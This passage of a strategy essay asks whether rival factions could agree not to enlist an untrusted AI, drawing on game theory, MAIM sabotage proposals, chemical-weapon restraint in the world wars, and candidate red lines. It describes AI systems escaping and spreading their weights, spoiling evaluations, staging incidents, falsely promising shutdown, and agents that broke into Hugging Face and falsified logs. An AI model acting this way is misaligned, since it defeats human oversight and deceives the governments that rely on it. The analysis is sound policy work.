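The prospect of future rounds can also stop deterring cheating if both sides know when the contest will end. Salib's warning about trade with AIs applies to any repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both sides will cheat in a known last round, so they will also cheat in the round before it, and so on back to the first. For his second tournament, Axelrod gave each match a small chance of ending after every round, so that no program could plan for the last one.

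People don't always reason this way, and they don't always have to. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that even a small chance that the other player is committed to tit for tat can keep rational players cooperating until near the end. Above L = 310, the two factions are in an assurance game, so cooperation need not unravel from the last round, because both can hold back in that round if each trusts the other to.

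### Whether AI would make the contest decisive

Those who expect a decisive contest mostly have in mind what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research carried out entirely by AIs. If each generation quickly builds a better one, a lead of a few months could grow into the decisive military advantage that Katzke and Futerman assume. The think tank IAPS, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that no particular threshold matters. A country that reached superintelligence a week after its rival would probably be safe, provided the gap in capabilities stayed small.

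Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the gap would become large. They argue that progress might be gradual, the country behind could steal the leader's model, and nuclear forces could probably survive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small steps that arrive unevenly, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon. The political scientist James Fearon discusses the survival of nuclear forces at more length in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues. He argues that nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

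Fearon's argument is persuasive about the United States and China but barely applies to a rebel army with no nuclear weapons. Wars between weaker factions often end in total defeat even without AI. An AI that merely chose targets better might decide such a war, even if Mazarr is right about everything else.

A faction that expects the next round to be the last has the same reason to cheat whether or not it is right. In exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential*, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to the first country to get it favoured a more aggressive American response.

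### Turning one contest into many

One remedy, which Jervis suggests, is to split a large exchange into small ones so that there are repeated rounds. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines two parties who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second might cheat, so neither wants to pay first. If they take turns making small payments, each can see that by stopping it would lose the rest of the other's donation.

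The factions could similarly remove AI from their supply systems first, then from intelligence and finally from targeting, checking each other at every stage. Suppose they split the worked example into ten equal steps at L = 100. A faction that cheats on one step gains 2.1 points but loses 1.5 for each step still to come. That deters cheating while two or more steps are still to come, but not at the end, and cooperation could start to unravel there. Leaving the end date open or making the last steps very small would help.

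A step-by-step agreement works only if the steps are small and both sides can see them. A faction can dismantle its connections to drone swarms one at a time, but it can copy an AI's weights in a single night. Small steps also make cheating easier, because a faction can enlist the AI gradually if each new use is too minor to give its rival a clear reason to abandon the agreement.

The factions could instead tie the promise to dealings that matter to both, such as prisoner exchanges or trade across the front line. At L = 100, a faction gains 21 points by enlisting the AI alone, so the dealings it would lose by breaking the promise must be worth more than that. But a faction that expects to win may not need prisoner exchanges much longer. Dealings with outsiders are a better guarantee, because they continue after the war.

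Outsiders might also be willing to punish a faction that cheats, because an AI that turned on everyone would endanger them too. They could close borders, stop arms deliveries or refuse to recognise a government that had won with the AI's help. In the earlier worked example, a penalty of more than 36 points that falls only on the faction that enlists the AI makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Getting outsiders to act together would be difficult, however. Oye argues that cooperation becomes harder as the number of parties grows, and some outsiders will want the cheat to win. Outsiders would also have little influence over a winner that no longer feared any of them.

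### Making defeat bearable

A faction has less reason to cheat if defeat would not ruin it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that if a side believes it is losing, it may see an existential threat and respond in extreme ways. Tan's treaty for sharing the gains from AI, discussed earlier, addresses the same fear.

In the worked example, suppose the factions agree that the loser will keep something worth s points, such as self-government in its own region, taken from the winner's 100. Mutual restraint is still worth 50, but a faction that enlists the AI alone now gets 81 − 0.72s − 0.1L. At L = 100, a guarantee of about 29 points is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

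Such a guarantee can also help when one faction doesn't want mutual restraint at all. If the rebels have only a 20% chance of winning unaided but an even chance when both sides enlist the AI, then at L = 100 they get 20 points from mutual restraint and 35 from mutual enlistment. Oye calls this *deadlock*. Repetition and trust can't solve it, because there is no outcome that both sides prefer. A guarantee of more than 25 points to the loser would give the rebels a reason to want restraint.

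But the guarantee is another promise, which the winner could break once the loser was helpless. It would be more credible if the weaker side already held what it was promised, such as territory, money abroad or a share of the army. The two sides would also have to agree on how much the weaker side gets. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that a long shadow of the future makes a deal easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last for decades.

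### Sabotage in place of a promise

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), would rely on threats instead. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect the great powers to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival, either because the rival might dominate them or because it might lose control of its AI. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

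A state would first spy on its rival's projects. If one looked dangerous, the state would secretly interfere with training, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The rival could back down at each stage. Knowing this, states would not try for superintelligence alone, and would have a reason to accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake.

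Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. It suits a contest that happens once because the victim acts before it has lost. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting violations and stopping them, and they see the threat of sabotage as a way to get both.

Sabotage deters a faction only if it does more than restore the balance. Suppose the government enlists the AI alone at L = 100 and the rebels have an 80% chance of disabling it before it can affect the war. The government gets 50 points if they succeed and 71 if they fail, for an average of 54.2, which is still more than the 50 it gets from restraint. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointing out that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it destroyed.

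The gap is small if sabotage is reliable. An extra loss, such as wrecked equipment, worth just over 5 points whenever sabotage succeeded would deter the government. If sabotage worked half the time, the extra loss would have to be 21 points, and if it worked a fifth of the time, 84.

### How reliable sabotage would be

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project. Its report *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers track training closely and could restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably disabled only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises the report mentions, the United States and China often sabotage each other and both carry on more slowly.

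Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but they argue that it would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down, and that refusing inspection would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would slow a determined state, but a weaker argument that MAIM would deter one, since a state that expected to dominate the world would probably put up with a delay.

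Critics also doubt that states could agree on when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI progress comes in small increments, unlike a nuclear missile launch, which is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and note that vague threats can work too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down its power grid. MIRI answers that a line at full automation leaves almost no room for error, and that foreign spies would struggle to tell when a rival had crossed it. States could demand inspections, but to back that demand with a threat, they would need a line they could already monitor. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

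Attacks might also start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Rehman and colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself and would be worse without agreed stages of escalation. They may be right about a race in which both sides already expect a decisive result. But if Mazarr is right that most leaders don't expect one, threatening data centres could lead them to start expecting it.

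The balance also depends on how secure AI projects are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, yet open enough for rival states to watch and damage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if defences improve too much, missiles will be the only threat left.

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would protect its infrastructure so well that neither could gain much by breaking the promise. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. Better defences would lower the trust threshold, as in the earlier civil war calculation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts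 resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

### A faction that only runs the AI

MAIM is designed to stop states from building a new AI, which usually takes months and enormous data centres that are hard to hide. A faction that enlists an existing AI needs only its weights and enough hardware to run them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to spare data centres that run AI for consumers, but from the outside these could look much like a data centre where an AI was planning a war.

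Their strategy treats AI agents that are already loose as a problem of *nonproliferation*, which means keeping advanced chips and model weights out of dangerous hands. Nonproliferation could still stop a faction from getting a powerful AI, but it comes too late once the weights are public. In Veld's story, Agent-4 posts its weights, so destroying one host's computers leaves dozens of other hosts still running it.

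Sabotage could still work in a smaller conflict. If the rebels knew that the government's AI ran in a single data centre, they could cut its power or attack the links between it and the government's weapons. Because the government would already be using the AI, they would have less time to act than a state watching a long training run. The best tool for a cyberattack might also be the same untrusted AI. The rebels would then have to enlist it themselves, and if the two copies shared goals, they couldn't count on their copy to attack the government's.

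## Chemical weapons: restraint that failed in 1915 and held in Europe after 1939

Britain and Germany fought each other for more than five and a half years in the Second World War without using poison gas on each other's armies or cities, although both had plenty of it. Each thought its survival was at stake, and no court could have punished either for breaking its promise not to use gas. Most of the same countries had made a similar promise before the First World War and abandoned it within nine months of the war's start.

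### Ypres and the gaps in the Hague declaration

Governments at the 1899 Hague peace conference agreed in their *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases." The promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the fighting. It also did not cover shells that scattered shrapnel as well as gas, because they had more than one purpose, or gas cylinders, because they were not projectiles.

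French soldiers took some tear-gas grenades to the front in 1914. In October, German guns at Neuve-Chapelle fired shrapnel shells containing an irritant so weak that the Allies didn't notice it. In January 1915 the Germans fired tear-gas shells at the Russians, but the weather was too cold for the liquid to evaporate.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine into the French lines. The soldiers there died or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The German command had treated the attack as a trial and had few reserves to send through the gap. Germany maintained that the declaration did not cover cylinders and that France had used gas first. According to the history website Bunk, accusations over who had broken the declaration became part of the propaganda war.

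The British commander in France asked London for similar weapons the next day. His troops had crude masks within weeks, so Germany had the full benefit of surprise for only one battle. The British released their own chlorine at Loos on 25 September, five months after Ypres. By the end of the war, a quarter of the artillery shells both sides fired contained chemicals, according to the International Churchill Society (2022).

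### A promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 closed the gaps in the earlier wording by banning all use of poison gas and biological weapons in war between its parties. It did not ban making or storing gas, and it provided no means of checking compliance. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says the Protocol also implicitly excludes civil wars.

When France ratified the Protocol in 1926, it reserved the right to observe the ban only towards other parties, and only as long as its enemies and their allies observed it too. Many other countries added a similar reservation, known as a *reciprocity clause*. In practice, these clauses turned the Protocol into a promise not to use gas first. *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that a government could then present its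 stockpile as a way of enforcing the treaty.

By the end of 1939, each of the main belligerents suspected its enemies of being ready to start a gas war. SIPRI concludes that none of them was. They all built up their stocks, which by 1941 or 1942 were large enough to make first use a realistic option. This was a spiral of the kind Jervis describes, but it did not lead to gas attacks.

### Fear of retaliation

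The United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany about 70,000 and Britain about 40,000, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). Germany also had tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had. The Allies had no confirmed intelligence about these agents until they captured tabun weapons in April 1945.

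In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas on Soviet forces, Britain would use it on military targets throughout Germany. President Roosevelt made a similar threat to Japan the next month and to all the Axis powers in 1943. These threats became more frightening as Germany lost control of the air. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, testified at the Nuremberg trials that sensible army officers considered gas warfare insane because German cities had no protection from it. In 1945, about 25 million Germans still had no gas mask.

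Germany also overestimated its enemies. Its experts couldn't believe that the Allies had failed to discover nerve agents. According to an often repeated story, the United States stopped publicly mentioning its insecticide research to hide its work on DDT, and the Germans took this as a sign that it had discovered nerve agents.

Fear of retaliation explains less of Germany's restraint in the first years of the war, when Germany could bomb Britain much more easily than Britain could bomb Germany. But Germany had little use for gas then, because its armies relied on speed, and contaminated ground and extra supplies would have slowed them down. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro adds in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000) that many of the newest agents were not ready to use as weapons and that raw materials were running short.

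By 1944, Germany had more to gain from using gas, but it was also more exposed to retaliation. An American expert later estimated that German gas could have delayed the Allied landings in Normandy by six months, but Allied bombers could have retaliated against German cities. It was partly luck that Germany had the least to gain from gas when it was safest from retaliation.

### When leaders were tempted

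In July 1944, as German V-1 flying bombs fell on London, Churchill told his military advisers that he might want to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas. He would do so only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He thought moral objections were absurd and compared them to changing fashions in women's skirts.

Churchill's advisers replied that using gas would take bombers away from more effective attacks and would not be decisive. They also thought Germany would probably retaliate against England, and perhaps against Allied prisoners of war. He was unconvinced, but complained that he could not defeat "the parsons and the warriors at the same time."

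That autumn some of Hitler's closest associates, including the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, pressed him to use nerve agents. Hitler suggested at a conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance, but nobody supported him and he dropped the idea. Speer said while on trial that he had also diverted raw materials away from the gas factories, though he had reason to make himself look sensible. Goebbels demanded nerve agents again after the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Historians disagree about whether Hitler authorised gas in the last months of the war. The threat of retaliation had less force by then, because the most extreme Nazi leaders had little left to lose.

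### Armies that disliked gas

Legro doubts that fear of retaliation alone explains why gas went unused. In *Cooperation under Fire*, he argues that the habits and beliefs of military organisations did more to determine which limits held. Many British officers disliked gas because it had brought civilian chemists into their work and complicated the battlefield. The air force preferred explosives, and German generals preferred weapons that didn't slow them down.

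He tests this idea on accidents in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that Polish leaders had not ordered it, and a senior general stopped the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The gas spread through the harbour and over the town, and the Allies tried to hide the release. At Anzio in 1944, a German shell hit an Allied gas store and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident.

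By contrast, Britain bombed Berlin after a stray German raid on London in 1940. The British air force had prepared for that kind of war.

These cases show that an ambiguous incident does not always start a spiral. They are weaker evidence that military culture was the reason, since officers who feared retaliation would also have wanted to play the incidents down. Legro points out that Britain ignored Japan's use of gas in China in 1942, when India was vulnerable to a gas attack, and was still ignoring it in June 1944, when India was safer. But Britain still had reason to fear retaliation then, because German gas could have reached England.

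In at least one case, German officials began preparing to retaliate before confirming that gas had been used. After a British raid on Kassel in October 1943, many of the dead had turned such strange colours that officials thought the bombers had dropped gas. They stopped their preparations after doctors examined the bodies and found that the fires had killed them.

### A moral taboo

Another explanation is that people had come to see gas as a weapon no decent country would use. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) attributes this taboo to moral campaigning, a growing tradition of non-use, lucky timing and power politics. The British politician Julian Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, thinks the Geneva Protocol had almost no effect and deterrence alone explains the restraint.

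Lewis is probably right about Germany. The Nazi regime murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps, so it had no moral objection to gas. Lewis's explanation works less well for the United States, which had not ratified the Protocol and had little to fear from direct retaliation. Roosevelt hated gas, and military planners gave little thought to using it first because they expected him to refuse.

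Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Germany's surrender in May removed the danger to England. General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, then argued for using gas on Japanese troops holding out in caves. Japan had produced only about 7,500 tons of chemical agents and could not have used them effectively against American forces away from its home islands. Nearly 40% of Americans supported using gas, up from about a quarter in 1943. Admiral William Leahy objected that Roosevelt had ruled out first use, and Marshall apparently never took the plan to President Truman. The war ended in August, so the taboo had to restrain the United States with little help from deterrence for only about three months.

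### Victims who could not reply

In other conflicts, governments used gas on enemies who could not retaliate with it. Britain used it against Bolshevik forces in 1919, as Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) notes. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol.

Japan's conduct is especially informative because it fought several enemies at once. It used gas repeatedly in China but, according to the reference publisher ABC-CLIO, took care not to use it on American or British troops. In the summer of 1944 it withdrew gas stocks from forward areas, in case a reckless commander provoked the United States by using them. Japan had the same leaders, with the same attitude to gas, against China and against the Western Allies. The main difference was the enemy's ability to retaliate.

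Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. Governments met in Paris in January 1989 and reaffirmed the Protocol, but the war was already over. In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Price observes that the attack moved outsiders to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

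### What the 1993 Convention added

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans developing, making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them. SIPRI (1997) describes its verification measures as elaborate. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use such weapons. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) explains that this promise binds them whatever anyone else does, and that most countries have withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol.

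A country that suffers a gas attack can therefore no longer lawfully reply with gas. It has to rely on other weapons, on inspectors and on help from outside. In 2023 inspectors confirmed that the parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tons. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tons, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

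### How an enlisted AI would differ

Two factions considering an untrusted AI could be in a similar position to Britain and Germany if each could enlist the AI soon after the other did. If one had no computing hardware, its position would be closer to Ethiopia's, and its rival would have little reason to fear a response in kind.

Even if both factions could strike back equally, they might not hold back. A gas attack could win a battle, but the victim usually survived to retaliate, whereas an AI might end the contest before the other faction could respond.

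Germany wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents, which made it more cautious because it expected to suffer from them only if it attacked first. A faction that wrongly believed its rival was about to enlist a decisive AI would instead have a reason to enlist that AI sooner.

Gas had no aims of its own, so people alone decided how to interpret the accidents at Bari and Anzio. An AI that wanted both sides to enlist it could stage an incident or tamper with the evidence. Investigators might then be unable to trust computer records the way the doctors at Kassel could trust what they found in the bodies.

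Using gas also required factories, shells, masks and trained troops, so reluctant officials had many chances to obstruct it. A desperate leader might need only a few technicians to enlist an AI, and generals might not be reluctant to use it. They disliked gas largely because it slowed their armies down, whereas an AI that chose targets and planned attacks would speed them up. If Legro is right about military culture, the armies that resisted gas might be among the first to want the AI.

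## Which line both sides could recognise

Two factions that want to refuse an untrusted AI need the same idea of what they are refusing. If one thinks restraint means never running the AI and the other thinks it means keeping the AI away from missiles, the second can follow its own rule and still seem to the first to be cheating. Britain and Germany did not have this problem with gas, because both knew what counted as using it.

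### Meeting without arranging to

*Focal point* is Schelling's term for a solution that people converge on without agreement because it stands out to all of them. *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025), a blog post, quotes his example of a man who loses his wife in a department store when they haven't agreed where to meet. Each tries to think of a place so obvious that the other is sure to find it obvious too. A more convenient place doesn't help if only one of them thinks of it.

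When enemies look for a limit, each would like it to be slightly more favourable to itself. Neither has much reason to stop at one point rather than the next unless it expects the other side to stop there too.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applies this to gas. Armies could have used gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning, and he thinks some of these rules might have made sense. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit. Both sides could recognise "no gas" without guessing. The Hague declaration of 1899 had tried a finer line, banning only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, and Germany got around it by releasing gas from cylinders.

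Sides that are already fighting communicate mostly through their actions, which makes detailed terms hard to convey. In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips before attacking American targets, so that their raids could count as starting in North Korea. Diplomats who are negotiating have too many possible wordings to choose from, and Schelling thinks a conspicuous line helps them too.

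### Why small nuclear weapons stayed forbidden

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling asks how the line around nuclear weapons survived. By about 1960, a nuclear weapon could be less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought the taboo should apply only to weapons as large as the Hiroshima bomb, which would have been right if destruction were all that mattered.

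President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to get rid of the taboo on nuclear weapons. In 1953 he told the National Security Council that the United States should break down what he called a false distinction. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else." But the distinction survived, and in 1964 President Johnson said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. He pointed out that no nation had used a nuclear weapon for 19 years. Schelling thinks those years were part of the reason for continuing not to use them.

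Some people defended the line against using nuclear weapons because they felt these weapons were different in kind. Others argued that there was no natural stopping place after the first one. A government that allowed itself ten would have to explain why not eleven, and one that bombed an airfield would soon find a bridge that seemed almost as important. The same argument applied to even the smallest nuclear weapon, so its size did not justify using it. The belief that one nuclear explosion would lead to more also supports itself, because it makes leaders reluctant to set off the first.

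The neutron bomb, designed to kill people with radiation while doing less damage to buildings, met opposition partly because it was comparatively mild. Opponents feared that governments would be tempted to use it where they would never use other nuclear weapons. President Carter put off its production in 1978, but President Reagan went ahead with it in 1981.

NATO and the Soviet Union also spent heavily on conventional forces in Europe. Soviet officials denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear, but they paid for aircraft that would have been useful only in a non-nuclear war. Schelling counts this as arms control that neither side acknowledged. A faction that keeps up its ability to fight without AI could reassure its rival in the same way, and would have less to fear if the rival cheated.

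### Why AI has no obvious line

The closest equivalent of "no gas" would be "no AI", but it is too late for that. War on the Rocks (2026) lists military uses that include analysing intelligence, recommending targets, steering vehicles and back-office work. Daryl Kimball, who directs the American nonprofit Arms Control Association, notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the commander of America's nuclear forces has called AI "integral" to their mission. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Any line the factions draw would have to permit some AI, which raises the same questions as "some gas".

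Whether an AI is untrusted depends on what its users know about it, unlike whether a shell contained gas, which a chemist can establish. Suspicion also comes in degrees. A government might think there is a 2% chance that one model has aims of its own and a 10% chance that another does, while its rival estimates the reverse.

Even factions that suspect the same model may not be able to use the model itself as the line, because one copy can schedule ambulances while an identical copy chooses targets. The copies may differ only in what they are connected to and what their users let them do. The first nuclear explosion in a war would be unmistakable, but outsiders may see nothing when a faction moves an AI from scheduling ambulances to choosing targets.

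### Five candidate lines

| Proposed line | Is it simple? | Is a breach visible? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI that has failed a stated evaluation | Only if both accept the test | Rarely | AIs that hide their aims or that nobody has tested |
| No AI that its own developer has withdrawn | Mostly | The withdrawal is, but later use may not be | AIs that the developer trusts or can't afford to lose |
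| No escaped or stolen model | Yes, for an exact copy | Sometimes | A faction's own AI |
| No AI in command of weapons | Until someone has to define "command" | Only to inspectors | Intelligence, planning, cyberattacks and persuasion |
| No AI acting without a human who can stop it | Only in wording | Hardly ever | AIs whose supervisors don't know when to stop them |

If the line were a failed test, the factions would have to agree on the test, the pass mark and who runs it. In a sign of movement on methods, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Even a shared test could miss the most dangerous AIs, because an AI able to betray its users may also be able to spoil the test, as Agent-4 does in Veld's story. The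 rule would also discourage testing, because an untested AI hasn't failed. A faction whose AI did fail could retrain it slightly and call it a new model. Requiring every AI to pass before use would remove the incentive to avoid testing, but it would make agreement on the test even more important.

Withdrawal by the developer is a single, often public event, and neither faction has to judge the AI. This line would have covered Agent-4 once its maker had carried out the order to terminate it. But developers also retire models because they are old or expensive, so the rule would need to say which reasons count. The developer may also belong to one of the factions. An American company could withdraw a model that China had copied and keep using a closely related one. A faction that builds its own AI can comply by never withdrawing it.

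A ban on escaped or stolen models depends on where a model came from, so two factions could agree on it even if they disagreed completely about the model's aims. It would cover an escaped AI that offers itself to anyone who will host it. Investigators who obtained a copy could compare its weights with the original's. A thief could make that harder by training the stolen model further or by using its answers to train a new one, and at some point the result is arguably the thief's own work. The ban would not cover copies of a model whose developer had published the weights, because those copies would not be stolen.

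"Escaped" also needs a definition. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Agents that exceed their permissions differ from a model whose weights have left its developer's computers, though both are out of control. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in the article, says Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a threshold even for notifying each other of such incidents.

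The larger weakness of this line is that it mainly restrains factions without a strong AI of their own. It would not have stopped the committee in *AI 2027* from keeping Agent-4, which an American company had built. A weaker faction would notice that the rule did not restrain its rival.

A ban on putting AI in command of weapons would bind both factions. Under a definition the Pentagon has used since 2012, a human is *in the loop* if the weapon needs a person to select and authorise each target. A human *on the loop* can interrupt the weapon, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) explains both terms. A drone looks the same from the battlefield under either arrangement. A faction could also move gradually from AI that suggests targets to officers who approve its suggestions every few seconds,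 with a human formally in the loop throughout. Agent-4 did much of its damage by strengthening criminals and sabotaging other countries' software, which this ban would allow.

The last candidate, requiring a human who can stop the AI, covers policing and cyberattacks as well as weapons. But nobody can observe from across a front line whether a human has that ability, and even the host may be wrong about it. Agent-4 promised the governments it approached that they could shut it down, so they could have claimed to be following the rule. One person might nominally supervise a thousand copies, and stopping those would not stop copies elsewhere. Russia has objected to terms like "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they lack a clear legal definition. Moscow may have other reasons for objecting, but the lack of a definition is a real problem.

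The ban on escaped or stolen models comes closest to Schelling's idea of a focal point, because it depends on whether an event has happened rather than on a judgement. A rule about weapons would be easier to check if it covered physical connections rather than command. Kimball suggests keeping AI for early warning physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority, and two factions could similarly agree that no computer running the AI may have any link to a weapon. An inspector could look for a cable or a radio, but this would not detect an officer who reads the AI's advice off a screen and types it into a separate system.

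### What Washington and Beijing have stated

The clearest line that the United States and China have both put in writing is narrower than any of these. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the statement.

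The statement is simple because it rests on a threshold that everyone already recognised. Read literally, it rules out an AI that decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon. Neither government probably gave up much by agreeing to that. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he worries more about AI in intelligence, sensors and planning, where it could shape what leaders believe without their knowing. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that commanders under pressure may have to choose from a list of options that an algorithm has written. An untrusted AI that wrote the list would influence the decision even though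 a human made it.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France used broader wording, promising human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The United States made much the same promise again in May 2026. "Informing" would cover the intelligence that worries Shanahan, but somebody has to decide which actions are critical, and the Arms Control Association points out that the nuclear states have no agreed definitions.

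Neither version would help the government and rebels in the civil war example, who have no nuclear weapons. The United States and China could also keep to the 2024 statement while untrusted AIs directed a conventional war between them.

China's wording of September 2026 goes much further. War on the Rocks quotes the official Chinese account of Xi's visit to the White House as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control." The American account recorded an agreement to hold talks and report incidents. The Chinese phrase might rule out every untrusted AI if read strictly, because users can't be sure they control an AI that might have its own aims. But a loose reading rules out nothing, since any government can say its AI is under control and may believe it. Both sides could share this goal, but the phrase doesn't identify an act that would break the rule.

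Bessent has since reported a position in between. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said both agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi repeated that AI should always remain under human control.

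If both governments confirmed Bessent's version, the line would extend to conventional war. But they would have to agree on what "major" means. A president who approved an invasion would also count as "involved" even if an AI planned it and then ran the fighting.

### The harmless help a crude line forbids

An AI that neither faction trusts with missiles might still find better treatments for the wounded, so a crude line that banned all use of it would lead to avoidable deaths on both sides.

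In the worked example at L = 400, each faction gets 50 points from mutual restraint and 5 if both enlist the AI. Suppose a finer line would permit harmless uses, but its ambiguity would add a 10% chance that restraint collapses and both enlist the AI. That risk lowers each faction's expected score by 4.5 points, so the finer line is justified only if the harmless help is worth more than that. The case for a crude line is stronger when the AI is more dangerous. At L = 1,000, the harmless help has to be worth more than 10.5 points.

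In the civil war example, the ambiguity came from a single test that the government might have run for innocent reasons. If both sides had treated any test as a breach, a government that wanted restraint would have had a strong reason not to run one. Limits on bombing drew finer distinctions than the ban on gas, and they became unclear and broke down in 1940.

However, factions won't keep a rule that forbids too much. If hospitals on both sides already depend on the AI, each side will break a total ban and see the other breaking it. The factions might do better with a narrower rule that has no exceptions, such as the ban on any link to a weapon.

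Harmless uses can also weaken a line. In the 1970s, American arms controllers and energy experts rejected a plan to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. Schelling saw people dismiss it without argument, as if the objection were obvious. The main objection to peaceful nuclear explosions in general was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. When Dulles discussed atomic bombs for the besieged French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, he apparently wanted to make the bombs acceptable elsewhere as well as to save the garrison. Agent-4's hosts got used to it in a similar way, by starting with low-stakes tasks.

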